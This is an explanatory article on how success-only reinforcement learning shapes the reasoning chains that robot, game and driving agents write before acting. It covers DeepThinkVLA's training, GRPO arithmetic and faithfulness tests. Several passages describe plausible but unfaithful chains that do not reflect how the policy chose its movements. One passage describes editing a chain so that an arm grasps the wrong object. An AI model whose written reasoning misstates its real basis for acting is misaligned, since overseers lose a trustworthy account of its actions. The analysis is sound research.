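# Training embodied agents on task success: what it does to the reasoning they write before acting

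## Agents that write out their reasoning before acting

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts in a physical or simulated environment, for example by moving a robot arm, steering a car or doing household chores in a game. Before each action, some embodied agents write a short text, called a reasoning chain, that describes the scene and the next step. They then compute the action with that text as part of their input. Developers often train such agents further by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and training makes the outputs that led to success more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the agent completed the task, not on whether its reasoning was true. An agent can therefore get better at its task while its reasoning chain is false, vague or irrelevant to its movements. This matters to anyone who reads the chain to find out why the agent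 moved as it did.

A policy is a function that turns an agent's observations into actions. DeepThinkVLA, a policy introduced by Yin, Lin and colleagues in *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), generates a chain of reasoning before it acts. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) prints the chain it generates at the start of a common task for simulated robot arms, "turn on the stove". In six short sentences, the chain locates the stove at the right-middle of the image, mentions the knob and the nearby arm, gives rotating the knob as the immediate goal, and ends, "Turn the knob on the stove." The policy then outputs an action chunk, a run of ten motor commands that each have six numbers for the arm's movement and one for the gripper. Ten simulation steps later, it receives a new image and generates a new chain and chunk. Trinh and colleagues stopped each rollout, or complete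 attempt at the task, after 300 steps, so a rollout contained at most thirty chains.

### Robots, games and cars

DeepThinkVLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands or a path to follow. Developers usually build such a policy by training a vision-language model further on robot demonstrations. The vision-language model has learned from images and text on the internet, which gives the policy knowledge of objects and language that robot data alone could not. Most VLA policies go straight from image to movement, but some have an intermediate step, which is not always text. *VLA-Δ* (2026) lists policies that compress the plan into internal vectors or interleave text with predicted images of the future. In *VLA-Thinker* (2026), the policy can call up further visual evidence partway through its reasoning. A person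 can read and rewrite only the parts of these intermediate steps that are text.

Vision-language agents in text-and-image games issue coarser commands. They receive a picture or written description of a room, write a chain of thought, and then give a command such as "open drawer 1". Other software converts the command into movement when needed.

Driving planners output a path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), the path is a series of waypoints, each giving a forward distance, a sideways distance and a heading relative to the car. Before the path, the planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, such as "yield" or "lane keeping". If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the planner might write that the next lane is clear and that the line between the lanes is dashed, and then name a lane change.

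One formula covers all these agents. Let o be the observation (images and instruction), z the reasoning chain and a the action. The policy π assigns a probability to each combination of chain and action:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) π(a | z, o)

The first factor, π(z | o), is the probability of generating the chain z after observing o. In the stove example, it determines how likely the policy is to write about the knob rather than a bowl. The second factor, π(a | z, o), is the probability of the action a given the chain and the observation. Yin and colleagues argue that this split makes learning easier because a vision-language model can already describe scenes, and a written subgoal narrows down the many motions that would fit an instruction.

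However, the observation appears in the second factor as well as the first. The policy computes its motor commands from the image, the instruction and the chain, and the formula doesn't fix how much each contributes. If π(a | z, o) has the same value for every z, the arm would move the same way whatever text the chain contained.

### Origins and purpose

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied "chain of thought", the step-by-step text that language models were already writing before an answer, to VLA policies. They were concerned that learned robot policies cope badly with situations outside their training data, so they trained a policy to write a plan, a subgoal and a description of its next motion before acting. In one experiment, they used a person's feedback to rewrite the chain once per rollout and gave the policy the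 new version. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

The experiment is good evidence that text can steer a robot and that a person can correct its behaviour by editing the text. It is weaker evidence that a policy's own chains of reasoning account for its movements in ordinary operation, because the improvement came from chains better than the ones the policy had generated.

Researchers want readable reasoning partly because a robot's mistakes have physical consequences. A person supervising a robot needs to see what it is about to do and be able to change it, and Trinh and colleagues observe that a written chain of reasoning allows both. They add that it also lets an attacker who gains write access to the text change what the robot does. Foutter and colleagues stress rare situations, such as the fallen tree, for which training data are scarce and reasoning from general knowledge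 might help.

Developers also hope that written reasoning will improve performance. Yin and colleagues describe a rollout in which the arm dropped a packet of butter. The policy wrote in its next chain of reasoning that the butter still had to go into the basket, and the arm picked it up again. By contrast, a policy without reasoning missed its grasp and kept repeating much the same motion. This is a single example, and it does not show that the written reasoning caused the recovery.

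### Imitation, reinforcement and reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded examples. For these policies, the examples are demonstrations, often by a person operating the arm remotely, with a reasoning chain attached to each moment. Another model usually writes these chains afterwards. The policy learns to generate text like the annotations and movements like those demonstrated, but Yin and colleagues point out that imitation alone cannot guarantee any link between the text and the movements.

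In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the policy's own attempts at a task, and training makes the better-scoring outputs more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the result of the attempt, such as 1 if the stove is on at the end and 0 if it is off. A process reward scores intermediate steps, such as whether the written reasoning puts the stove where the image shows it. A simulator can compute an outcome reward exactly, with almost no extra computation. A process reward requires a judge of the text, often another model, which can be wrong. DeepThinkVLA and VLA-Thinker both go through supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning on task success.

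### The test beds

Much of the evidence on robot arms comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks designed to study how robots learn one task after another. Each task has 50 human demonstrations. A task counts as complete when the simulated world meets a list of conditions, such as one object being on another, so the written reasoning itself is not scored. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each. Trinh and colleagues used the task files to work out how much each suite depends on language.

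| Suite | What differs between tasks | What the instruction must supply |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | where the target bowl stands | which of two identical bowls to move |
| LIBERO-Object | the object that goes into the basket | which object to move |
| LIBERO-Goal | the goal, with the same objects in the same places | the goal itself |
| LIBERO-Long | scene and goal, mostly with several steps | little, because the scene fixes the task |

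The stove belongs to LIBERO-Goal. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists "put the bowl on the stove" and "push the plate to the front of the stove" among the suite's tasks. The opening image fits all of these, so the policy can identify which one to carry out only from text. An experiment on the reasoning chain is therefore most informative in this suite.

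Current policies complete nearly all the standard LIBERO tasks, which leaves little room to measure improvement. LIBERO-Plus (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version whose 10,030 variants change the object layout, camera position, starting pose of the arm, wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. Modest changes reduced some policies' success rates from 95% to below 30%. The gap has since narrowed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one recent model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, with no extra training in between.

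Fei and colleagues also found that a policy can score well without using the text it receives. One policy did about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers changed the target in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arms still tended to carry out the original task. These experiments concerned instructions, but a policy that can ignore an instruction can presumably ignore a reasoning chain too.

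*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests two-armed robots of five types on 50 simulated tasks, randomising the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording of the instructions. Results for DeepThinkVLA cover twelve of these tasks, the longest of which take up to 650 steps.

The main game environment is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which pairs a text game with a visual simulation of the same rooms, so an agent can play in either. Its six types of household task include heating an object and putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. The agent often has to search drawers and cabinets first. A sample instruction in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) is to put a pillow in an armchair, and the available commands include "go to", "take", "open" and "heat".

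Driving studies often replace success with average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted path and the path an expert drove:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖aₜ − aₜ*‖

Here aₜ is the predicted waypoint at time t, aₜ* is the expert's, and the sum runs over T waypoints. A lower ADE is better. ADE can be computed from recorded drives without road testing, but it penalises any departure from the expert's path, even a safe one. Like the success check in LIBERO, it does not depend on the chain.

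### Five properties of a reasoning chain

The purposes described above require different things of the chain. An operator who edits it needs the edit to change the agent's motion, while an accident investigator needs it to contain the real reason the agent moved as it did. Discussions of machine reasoning often conflate five properties, though a chain can have some of them without the others.

A chain is plausible if it reads as a sensible account of the scene and the task. The stove chain is plausible, and a reader can judge this from the text and the image without running the robot. Yin and colleagues used fixed rules to check 1,000 chains from their trained policy and found that 999 mentioned a relevant object. They rightly treat this as a check only on the form of the text, because a policy might have learned to turn the knob directly from the image and the instruction. Its chain would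 then be plausible but have no effect on the arm.

Functional reasoning raises task performance, but it need not be plausible. Suppose every demonstration of knob-turning came with the same garbled phrase, and the policy learned to rotate the gripper after generating it. The policy would turn on the stove more often when it generated the phrase, even though the phrase would mean nothing to a reader.

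Causal influence means that changing the chain changes the action. Trinh and colleagues left the instruction "turn on the stove" intact but replaced "stove" with "cream cheese box" throughout the chain. In one rollout, the arm lifted the cream cheese box. This influence is not functional, since it leads to the wrong object. Across LIBERO-Goal, swapping objects in the chain lowered success from 97.3% to 76.5%, so the chain affected the actions, but the arm still completed the commanded task in most rollouts.

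A chain is needed if performance falls without it. The usual test is masking, which replaces the chain with an empty placeholder at run time. A chain can influence the policy without being needed. A false chain may draw the arm to the cream cheese box, but with an empty chain the policy still has the image and the instruction "turn on the stove", which may be enough. Chains can also improve a policy through training without being needed at run time. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, Yin and colleagues measured 97.0% success for a policy trained with chains and 93.8% for the same design trained without them. When they masked the first policy's chains, its success fell only to 96.5%, which suggests that training had already built most of the benefit into the model's weights.

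Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the policy arrived at its action. Foutter and colleagues separate this from functional reasoning, and their formal definition depends on what happens to the action when someone overwrites a step of the chain. Faithfulness can fail even when the other four properties hold. In LIBERO-Goal the stove is always in the same place, so a policy could learn to reach for that spot whenever the word "stove" occurs in its chain. The chain would then be plausible and functional, changing the word would change the motion, and deleting the chain would lower success. But the chain would wrongly present the visible position of the knob as the basis for the movement. Moving the stove would expose the error, because the arm would still reach for the old spot. Fei and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when they moved target objects, and concluded that policies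 had memorised positions.

The same example shows the limits of reasoning-action consistency, the agreement between the action described in the chain and the action the robot performs. The chain ends with turning the knob, and the arm turns the knob. A faithful chain requires this agreement, but the two would also agree if the arm were following a memorised path. Even a faithful chain can lead to failure. A policy that mistakes a plate for the stove may generate a chain that locates the stove at the plate, then reach for the plate because of that reasoning and leave the stove off.

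## The training procedure, from demonstrations to task-success reward

Developers make several choices before introducing a reward that affect how much a policy's movements depend on its reasoning chain. In DeepThinkVLA, a well-documented example, Yin and colleagues started from π0-FAST, a VLA policy that maps images and instructions directly to movements. They changed how it generates output, added written reasoning to a set of demonstrations, and trained the policy to imitate them. Finally, they trained it in simulation with a reward for completing tasks.

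### One decoder for text and movement

An autoregressive language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from the ones before it. π0-FAST also generates its motor commands autoregressively, as a string of tokens, so the simplest way to add reasoning is to have the model write a chain of reasoning and then continue straight into the motor commands.

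When Yin and colleagues tried this, average success on LIBERO fell from 85.5% to 81.3%, and each query of the policy took four times as long. Most of the loss came from LIBERO-Goal, the suite in which the opening image does not determine what to do, where success dropped from 88.6% to 74.6%. The researchers suggest that generating text and motor commands in a single stream made the movements worse because text has a natural order, whereas the parts of a motor command, such as the shift and rotation of the gripper, can be determined at the same time.

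Their alternative uses a hybrid decoder (the decoder is the part of the network that generates output). It writes the chain one token at a time, then computes the whole action chunk in a single pass. Trained on the same annotated demonstrations, the model reached 96.8% success before any reinforcement learning. A query took 1.4 times as long as in π0-FAST, but only 0.175 times as long when an empty placeholder replaced the chain, so writing the chain takes nearly nine-tenths of the time in a normal query.

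Yin and colleagues credit the decoder with the whole 15.5-point difference between 81.3% and 96.8%. That comparison holds the reasoning constant, so it does not show how much the reasoning adds. Another of their experiments does, because it left the chains out of the demonstrations. After supervised fine-tuning on these, the hybrid policy reached 92.7%. DeepThinkVLA beat π0-FAST by 11 points at this stage. About seven of those points therefore came from the new decoder and the retraining, and about four came with the chains.

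The input begins with the images and the instruction, and the policy writes its chain after them, between two markers. The software then appends 70 slots, one for each of the seven numbers in each of ten motor commands. The slots are empty, so during training the policy cannot copy the recorded movement from its input. In one pass, the network assigns each slot one of 2,048 codes, which stand for values between −1 and 1.

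Networks of this type move information between positions through attention, and a mask determines which positions each one can draw on. A token in the chain can draw only on what precedes it. An action slot can draw on the chain, all the other slots, and the images and instruction directly. By design, then, information from the images and instruction can reach the actions without passing through the chain. The o in π(a | z, o), the notation introduced earlier, represents this direct input.

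The policy needs direct access to the image to move accurately, because an instruction to turn the knob, written in six short sentences, cannot give the knob's position to the nearest centimetre. A decoder that computed movements from the text alone would guarantee that the written reasoning affected them, but the arm would probably miss the knob. With direct access to the image, any dependence on the text has to come from the data and the reward.

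### Writing reasoning into the demonstrations

Public robot datasets usually contain images, instructions and movements, but no reasoning. Yin and colleagues added it in two stages. They first picked out keyframes, the moments when the gripper opened or closed, because these often mark boundaries between subtasks. A large commercial vision-language model wrote a reasoning chain for each keyframe. The researchers then trained a smaller model on these chains and used it to annotate the frames in between. Automatic checks removed malformed text and enforced consistency over time. This produced 273,465 annotated frames for LIBERO and 2,847,856 for RoboTwin 2.0.

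The policy later learns to write the kind of reasoning that the large model is instructed to produce. The large model receives all the keyframes of a demonstration at once, in order. For each keyframe, it must locate the relevant objects and justify an immediate subgoal in at most fifty words, then state the subgoal, which must match the change between that keyframe and the next.

The annotating model can therefore use what the operator did next when writing a reason for it. The operator's own reasons were not recorded. Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of text and movement in which the text was written after the movement and played no part in producing it. The annotations can still be accurate and useful, but a policy that imitates them learns to write an account that fits the coming movement, which is different from learning to derive the movement from the account.

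The instructions also tell the model not to state whether the previous subtask succeeded or failed, so the policy trains on few examples of error diagnosis. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's reasoning chains mostly name the next subgoal, and they leave conditional plans, such as what to do if a grasp fails, to future work.

They also applied their rule-based text check to 1,000 of the annotations, half from each dataset. All of them mentioned a relevant object, but 32 (3.2%) also mentioned an unexpected one. All 32 came from LIBERO, where they made up 6.4% of the sample. The check matched words against lists and did not look at the images. An annotation passes the spatial check if it contains a spatial term, so one that put the stove on the wrong side of the table would pass. It is unknown how often the training data contain such errors.

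*VLA-Thinker* uses a similar procedure. It finds keyframes with the same gripper rule, but a single model annotates every frame, and the chains at keyframes also include requests to zoom in on part of the image.

### Imitating the annotated demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns to assign high probability to the recorded chain and the recorded movement. For one frame, the quantity that training reduces is

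L = − Σₖ log π(zₖ | o, z₁…zₖ₋₁) − Σₘ log π(aₘ | o, z)

The first sum runs over the tokens of the annotated chain and the second over the 70 action codes. A perfect prediction would make each term zero. Yin and colleagues ran 150,000 updates of 128 frames each, or about 70 passes through the LIBERO annotations.

The policy can reduce the first sum by learning to describe scenes in the style of the annotations. It can reduce the second by using the chain, but also by using only the image and the instruction, since the action slots have access to these as well. If the image and instruction already determine the recorded movement, the chain adds no information, and training does not push the policy to use it. The action slots receive the annotated chain during fine-tuning, but in operation they receive whatever the policy has written, including its mistakes.

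An experiment in *VLA-Thinker* suggests that developers cannot skip supervised fine-tuning and rely on reward alone. The starting policy, which did not reason, scored 91.0% on LIBERO. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 95.0%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 97.5%. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage lowered the starting score to 88.2%. *VLA-Thinker* attributes the drop to the instability of learning from a sparse reward when the policy has no prior habit of structured reasoning. Such a policy must learn by trial and error how to write a chain of reasoning, when to request a zoomed image, and how to move afterwards, all from one success-or-failure signal per rollout.

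### From rollouts to a single update

Reinforcement learning begins with the policy attempting the same task several times from the same start. The attempts differ because the software samples the policy's outputs at random according to their probabilities. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), who apply the method to a policy without reasoning chains in *SimpleVLA-RL*, point out that some policies can't be sampled this way because they compute one fixed movement for each input. DeepThinkVLA can be sampled because it chooses among codes, each of which has a probability.

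Each rollout τ then receives a reward:

R(τ) = α_s · I_success + α_f · I_format

I_success is 1 if the simulator registers the task as complete and 0 otherwise. I_format is 1 if the chains have the correct layout and 0 otherwise. α_s and α_f weight the two terms. Yin and colleagues describe the format term as small and include it to keep the style of the text from drifting. They do not reward the chain's content. *VLA-Thinker* uses the same formula, with a layout that also covers its zoom requests.

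A reward of 1 means little by itself, because some tasks are easy. DeepThinkVLA's training therefore uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with others of the same task. For a group of G rollouts, the group-relative advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁…R_G)) / std(R₁…R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy attempts "turn on the stove" eight times and succeeds three times. If all the chains have the correct layout, the format reward adds the same amount to every rollout and drops out of the calculation. The weight α_s cancels as well, so the rewards can be taken as three ones and five zeros:

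mean = 3/8 = 0.375

std = √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484

advantage of a success = (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29

advantage of a failure = (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

GRPO then assigns this number to every token in the rollout. In a successful rollout with thirty queries, the first word of the first chain and the last gripper command both get +1.29. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

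Suppose that in one of the three successes, the policy wrote that the stove was on the left of the image when it was at the right-middle. The arm reached the knob anyway, because the action slots had direct access to the image. Each token of the false sentence gets +1.29, the same as each token of a true sentence in another success. In one of the five failures, the policy described the stove's location correctly, but the gripper slipped off the knob. Each token of that true sentence gets −0.77.

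Such accidents tend to average out over many groups. If a sentence has no effect on success, it will appear in both successes and failures, and the pushes toward and away from it will roughly cancel, whether the sentence is true or false. Yin and colleagues say that the comparison within a group selects for more functional reasoning, but this holds only for sentences that change the chance of success.

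The size of the advantage depends on how many rollouts in the group succeed.

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

A rollout with a rare result affects the policy update more than one with a common result. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the policy learns nothing about the task from that group. This is another reason to start with imitation, since a policy that never succeeds would learn nothing about the task from the reward.

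It also limits what a policy can learn from an easy benchmark. At a success rate of 96.8%, which DeepThinkVLA had reached before this stage, all eight rollouts would succeed in about 77% of groups if every task were equally hard (0.968⁸ ≈ 0.77). Most of the remaining groups would contain a single failure, and every token in that failed rollout would get an advantage of −2.65, whether the failure came from the reasoning, the grasp or bad luck. Li and colleagues discard uninformative groups, where every rollout has the same result, and keep sampling until every group in the batch has mixed results. On LIBERO-Long, this raised their policy's success rate by roughly 15 percentage points.

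The advantage enters the objective that training maximises:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ min(ωᵢⱼ Aᵢ, clip(ωᵢⱼ, 0.8, 1.28) Aᵢ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

θ stands for the weights of the network, E for the average over tasks and rollouts, and N for the number of tokens in a rollout. The ratio ωᵢⱼ is the new probability of token j in rollout i divided by its probability when the policy generated it. If a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 0.10, raising that probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.128, because the clip function removes any further gain. For a token in a failed rollout, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.08. These limits keep one lucky or unlucky group from changing the policy too much. The upper limit on the ratio is 1.28 instead of the usual 1.2 because, as Li and colleagues explain, a lower limit restricts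 how much unlikely tokens can gain probability and so reduces exploration.

Clipping comes from an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which does not require groups of rollouts. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies PPO to policies that produce a movement by gradually refining random noise.

The last term of the objective is a penalty for drifting from the supervised model, π_ref. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Yin and colleagues include it so that the policy retains what it learned from the demonstrations. Only this penalty and the format reward affect the wording of the chain independently of task success. The penalty keeps the text similar to what the supervised model would write, so if that model tends to give the wrong location for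 the stove, the penalty helps preserve the error.

### Weighting text against movement

A developer must also decide how to divide each update between the chain and the action. DeepThinkVLA weights every token equally, so the balance depends on length. Its annotated chains have up to fifty words, which is about as many tokens as the 70 that encode an action chunk, so text and movement have roughly equal weight. Longer chains would shift more of each update to text.

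Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem early, in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO and rewards from the game to train a seven-billion-parameter model on four card and number games and on ALFWorld. At each step, the model wrote a chain of thought and then a command. PPO needs the command's probability, and the obvious way to compute its logarithm is to add the log-probabilities of all the output tokens.

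The chain swamped the command in this sum. In ALFWorld, the log-probability of the chain averaged −20.3 and that of the command −0.4. In the four other games, the command's average rounded to zero, which means that the model was almost certain of the command once it had written the chain. This is unsurprising, because the required format led the model to end its chain by naming the command it should choose. Zhai and colleagues therefore scaled down the chain's contribution by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

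log π(a | o) ← λ log π(z | o) + log π(a | o, z)

The researchers tested different values of λ on NumberLine, a game in which the model moves a number to a target by adding or subtracting one. Training worked with λ between 0.3 and 0.5, and failed at 0.7 and above or at 0.1 and below. With a large λ, the wording of the chain dominated the update, although the game responded only to the command. The reward had little effect on the chain when λ was small, and since the chain almost entirely determined the command, training could do little to improve the command either. All the main experiments used values from 0.2 to 0.5.

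They also trained the model without chains. Its best success rate on NumberLine was 26.9%, against 89.4% with chains. In ALFWorld, it was 16.3% without chains and 21.7% with them, and in blackjack, chains made no difference. These are peak values from the training curves, which favour noisy runs, so the ALFWorld gap is somewhat uncertain, but the NumberLine gap is too large for this to matter.

These results do not carry over directly to robot arms, because in the games the chain could contain the entire action. For a robot arm, a chain that ends "Turn the knob on the stove" specifies none of the 70 numbers in the action, and the policy still has to work them out from the image. A robot policy can therefore improve a good deal through its movements alone, without changing the wording of its chains, which the model on NumberLine could hardly do. With a lower weight on the chain, training reinforces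 fewer accidental sentences in successful rollouts, but it also does less to promote sentences that help.

### What to reward

The simplest reward depends only on whether the task succeeded. Li and colleagues gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 and spread it evenly over all action tokens. They argue that such a reward works in many environments without modification, whereas hand-made rewards for intermediate steps, such as the distance to the goal, have to be redesigned for each task. Starting from a single demonstration per task, their policy improved from 17.1% to 91.7% on LIBERO-Long. It did so without writing any reasoning, so even in policies that do write reasoning, a large gain from reinforcement learning does not imply that the reasoning improved.

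A success flag does not record how the robot reached the result, and some developers add information about the path. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a reward that subtracts one point for each step until the task is done and a large amount if it fails, so a quick success scores higher than a slow one. A separate network learns to predict the number of steps remaining. In a group-relative scheme, a reward of this kind would break the tie between eight successful rollouts, but only by speed, so it would not penalize a fast rollout for a false chain of reasoning.

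Another approach is to score an output that comes between the reasoning and the motor commands. In *VLA-R1*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write a chain of reasoning and then give either a box around the part of the image to grasp or a series of points for the gripper to follow. They scored the box or points against human-checked annotations of real robot images, so training needed no rollouts.

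The usual measure for boxes is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is zero for any two boxes that do not overlap, however far apart they are, so the policy cannot learn from it which way to move its guess. Ye and colleagues used a variant, generalized intersection over union, which also takes into account the smallest box enclosing both and so keeps falling as the boxes move apart.

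For paths, they used a form of Fréchet distance. This pairs up the points of the predicted and the annotated path in order, finds the largest gap between any pair, and chooses the pairing that makes this largest gap as small as possible. Unlike a simple average over points, it respects the order in which the gripper visits them. The researchers added terms for differences in direction and in the length of each segment:

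D = min over pairings of max over pairs [ distance + λ_θ · angle + λ_r · |log(length ratio)| ]

The path reward is 1 minus this value, after the value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Another reward checks the layout of the output, as in DeepThinkVLA.

On images similar to the training data, the overlap between predicted and annotated boxes was 23.7% without chains or reinforcement learning, 28.4% with chains, and 36.5% with both. The average path error fell from 128.4 to 124.6 with chains and to 91.7 with both, with images scaled to 1,000 units wide. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement, especially in the paths. But Ye and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning without chains, so their experiment cannot show whether better reasoning produced the better paths.

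These rewards are more informative than a success flag, because a policy that reaches for the wrong bowl loses points for the box as well as for the outcome. They still do not test the chain, so a policy could write that the bowl is on the left, draw its box correctly on the right, and receive the full reward. But the box is a statement about the scene that a computer can check, so a developer could test the text against the scene by comparing the chain with the box.

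In driving, a developer can use the negative of the path error (ADE) as the reward, so that a path closer to the expert's scores higher. Ties between rollouts are then rare. Suppose a planner proposes four paths for the same scene, with errors of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 metres. Their group-relative advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Because none of these is zero, every path and the reasoning chain written before it contribute to the planner's training.

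However, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the errors. Errors of 5, 7, 9 and 11 centimetres give the same four advantages, although the differences between those paths hardly matter on the road. When a planner is already accurate, training can therefore strengthen one justification over another because of a two-centimetre difference in the path. The ADE also penalises safe departures from the expert's path, so a planner that writes a sound reason for a safe lane change loses reward if the expert waited.

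### Why the practice takes place in simulation

Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and early ones often fail. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), a software platform for training VLA policies, used PPO in simulation to improve a small policy one task at a time. Each task took 40 updates of 128 rollouts, or 5,120 rollouts in total. If a real robot needed one minute per attempt, including the time for someone to put the objects back, a single task would take about 85 hours of continuous operation. A simulator can run many copies of the scene in parallel and reset them instantly.

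Reasoning adds to the training time. Eight rollouts with thirty queries each require 240 reasoning chains, and the policy must write each one token by token before the arm can move. Yin and colleagues therefore regard a fast decoder as a precondition for this stage of training. Training *VLA-Thinker* through both stages in simulation took about three days on eight high-end GPUs.

Safety is the other obstacle. Yin and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning to train the version of DeepThinkVLA they tested on a physical two-armed robot, because reinforcement learning would have involved many failed grasps and collisions, which they considered unsafe without special protective systems. People operated the arms remotely to record demonstrations, and the same two-stage procedure added the chains. The policy made 20 attempts at each of three tasks. It stacked two bowls in 55% of attempts, passed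 a block from one gripper to the other in 45%, and arranged coloured blocks in order in 35%, for an average of 45%.

The researchers compare these figures with the reinforcement-learning version's results on the matching RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, which were 62%, 43% and 77%. The supervised version is a fairer comparison, and in simulation it scored 59%, 40% and 76%. With only 20 attempts per task, the standard error is about 11 points, so the bowls and the handover show no clear difference between simulation and reality. On the coloured blocks, the task with the most steps, success is clearly lower in reality, by about 40 points. The experiment had no version without chains, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning helped. Yin and colleagues limit their claims about reinforcement learning to simulation and name its safe extension to physical robots as a next step.

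Li and colleagues trained their policy in simulation and then ran it on a real robot, where it outperformed a version with only supervised training, though neither used real robot data. This suggests that what a policy learns from simulated success can carry over to a real robot, but their policy wrote no reasoning chains. The policy of Ye and colleagues did write them, and after reinforcement learning it completed 75% of 40 real-world attempts at moving an object along a predicted path, against 47.5% for an earlier policy. However, its rewards came from agreement with annotated images, not from the robot's own successes and failures.

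## Why a success reward leaves the reasoning undetermined

An outcome reward gives the same credit to two rollouts with the same movements, whether their reasoning is true or nonsense. The reward still affects the text, and the strength and direction of that effect depend on how much the text changes the chance of success.

### Two terms in one gradient

Consider a single query. The policy observes o, writes a chain z and outputs an action a, and the attempt earns a reward R of 1 or 0. Let b be the average reward for this task. Training changes the network's weights in the direction that raises expected success J fastest. Because the probability of chain and action together is π(z | o) π(a | z, o), its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient has two terms:

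∇J = E[(R − b) ∇log π(a | z, o)] + E[(R − b) ∇log π(z | o)]

The first term trains the action given the chain, and the second trains the chain. (Clipping and the division by the standard deviation change the size of the updates, but not this split.)

Now let V(z) be the probability of success once the policy has written z. Averaging over the actions that might follow z turns the second term into

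E[(V(z) − b) ∇log π(z | o)]

If the actions don't depend on the chain, V(z) equals b for every z, so the bracket and the whole term are always zero. The same happens if different chains lead to different movements that succeed equally often, such as approaching the knob from either side.

The term is zero only on average, so individual batches still change the text at random. The format reward and the drift penalty limit how far these changes can accumulate. The same network also computes both text and movement, so an update that improves the grasp also changes the text. None of these influences depends on whether the reasoning describes the scene accurately.

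In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured a similar split in language agents trained on puzzles and games. They sorted the tasks into six groups by how much the reward varied between attempts at the same task. The part of the gradient that came from the task grew with this variation, while the part that came from the drift penalty and a bonus for varied output was about the same size in all six groups. Where nearly every attempt had the same result, the second part dominated the update, and Wang and colleagues argue that this pushes the text toward templates that would fit any input. DeepThinkVLA's objective has no such bonus, but its drift penalty also still acts when all eight rollouts succeed.

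Credit is also imprecise within a chain. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) points out that training updates flawed steps and filler words as strongly as valid inferences, because every token gets the same advantage. The paper's method gives more weight to tokens that the final answer is more sensitive to, and accuracy improved by an average of 3.60% over GRPO. However, this directs credit to text that influences the answer, whether or not that text is true.

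### A policy that opens a drawer

Suppose the task is to open the left drawer. The policy writes "left" with probability q and "right" otherwise. The arm goes to the left drawer with probability p_L after "left" and p_R after "right". The chance of success is

J = q p_L + (1 − q) p_R

A network does not store q directly. It computes a score s, and q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Since q changes with s at the rate q(1 − q), the pressure on the chain is

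dJ/ds = q(1 − q)(p_L − p_R)

With q at 0.5, the pressure depends on how the arm responds to the text.

| Arm's response to the text | p_L | p_R | Pressure toward "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows it | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.20 |
| mostly ignores it | 0.9 | 0.85 | +0.0125 |
| does the opposite | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.20 |

The pressure in the second row is a sixteenth of that in the first. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which narrows the gap to a factor of about eleven but also magnifies the effect of luck. Telling success rates of 0.90 and 0.85 apart with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) would take about 350 rollouts with each word, while telling 0.9 from 0.1 would take only a handful.

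The pressure also depends on the factor q(1 − q). If the policy writes "left" only 1% of the time, the pressure in the first row falls from 0.20 to 0.008, because the policy rarely tries the right word. So if supervised fine-tuning teaches the policy a confident mistake, reinforcement learning has little chance to correct it, even when the arm follows the text.

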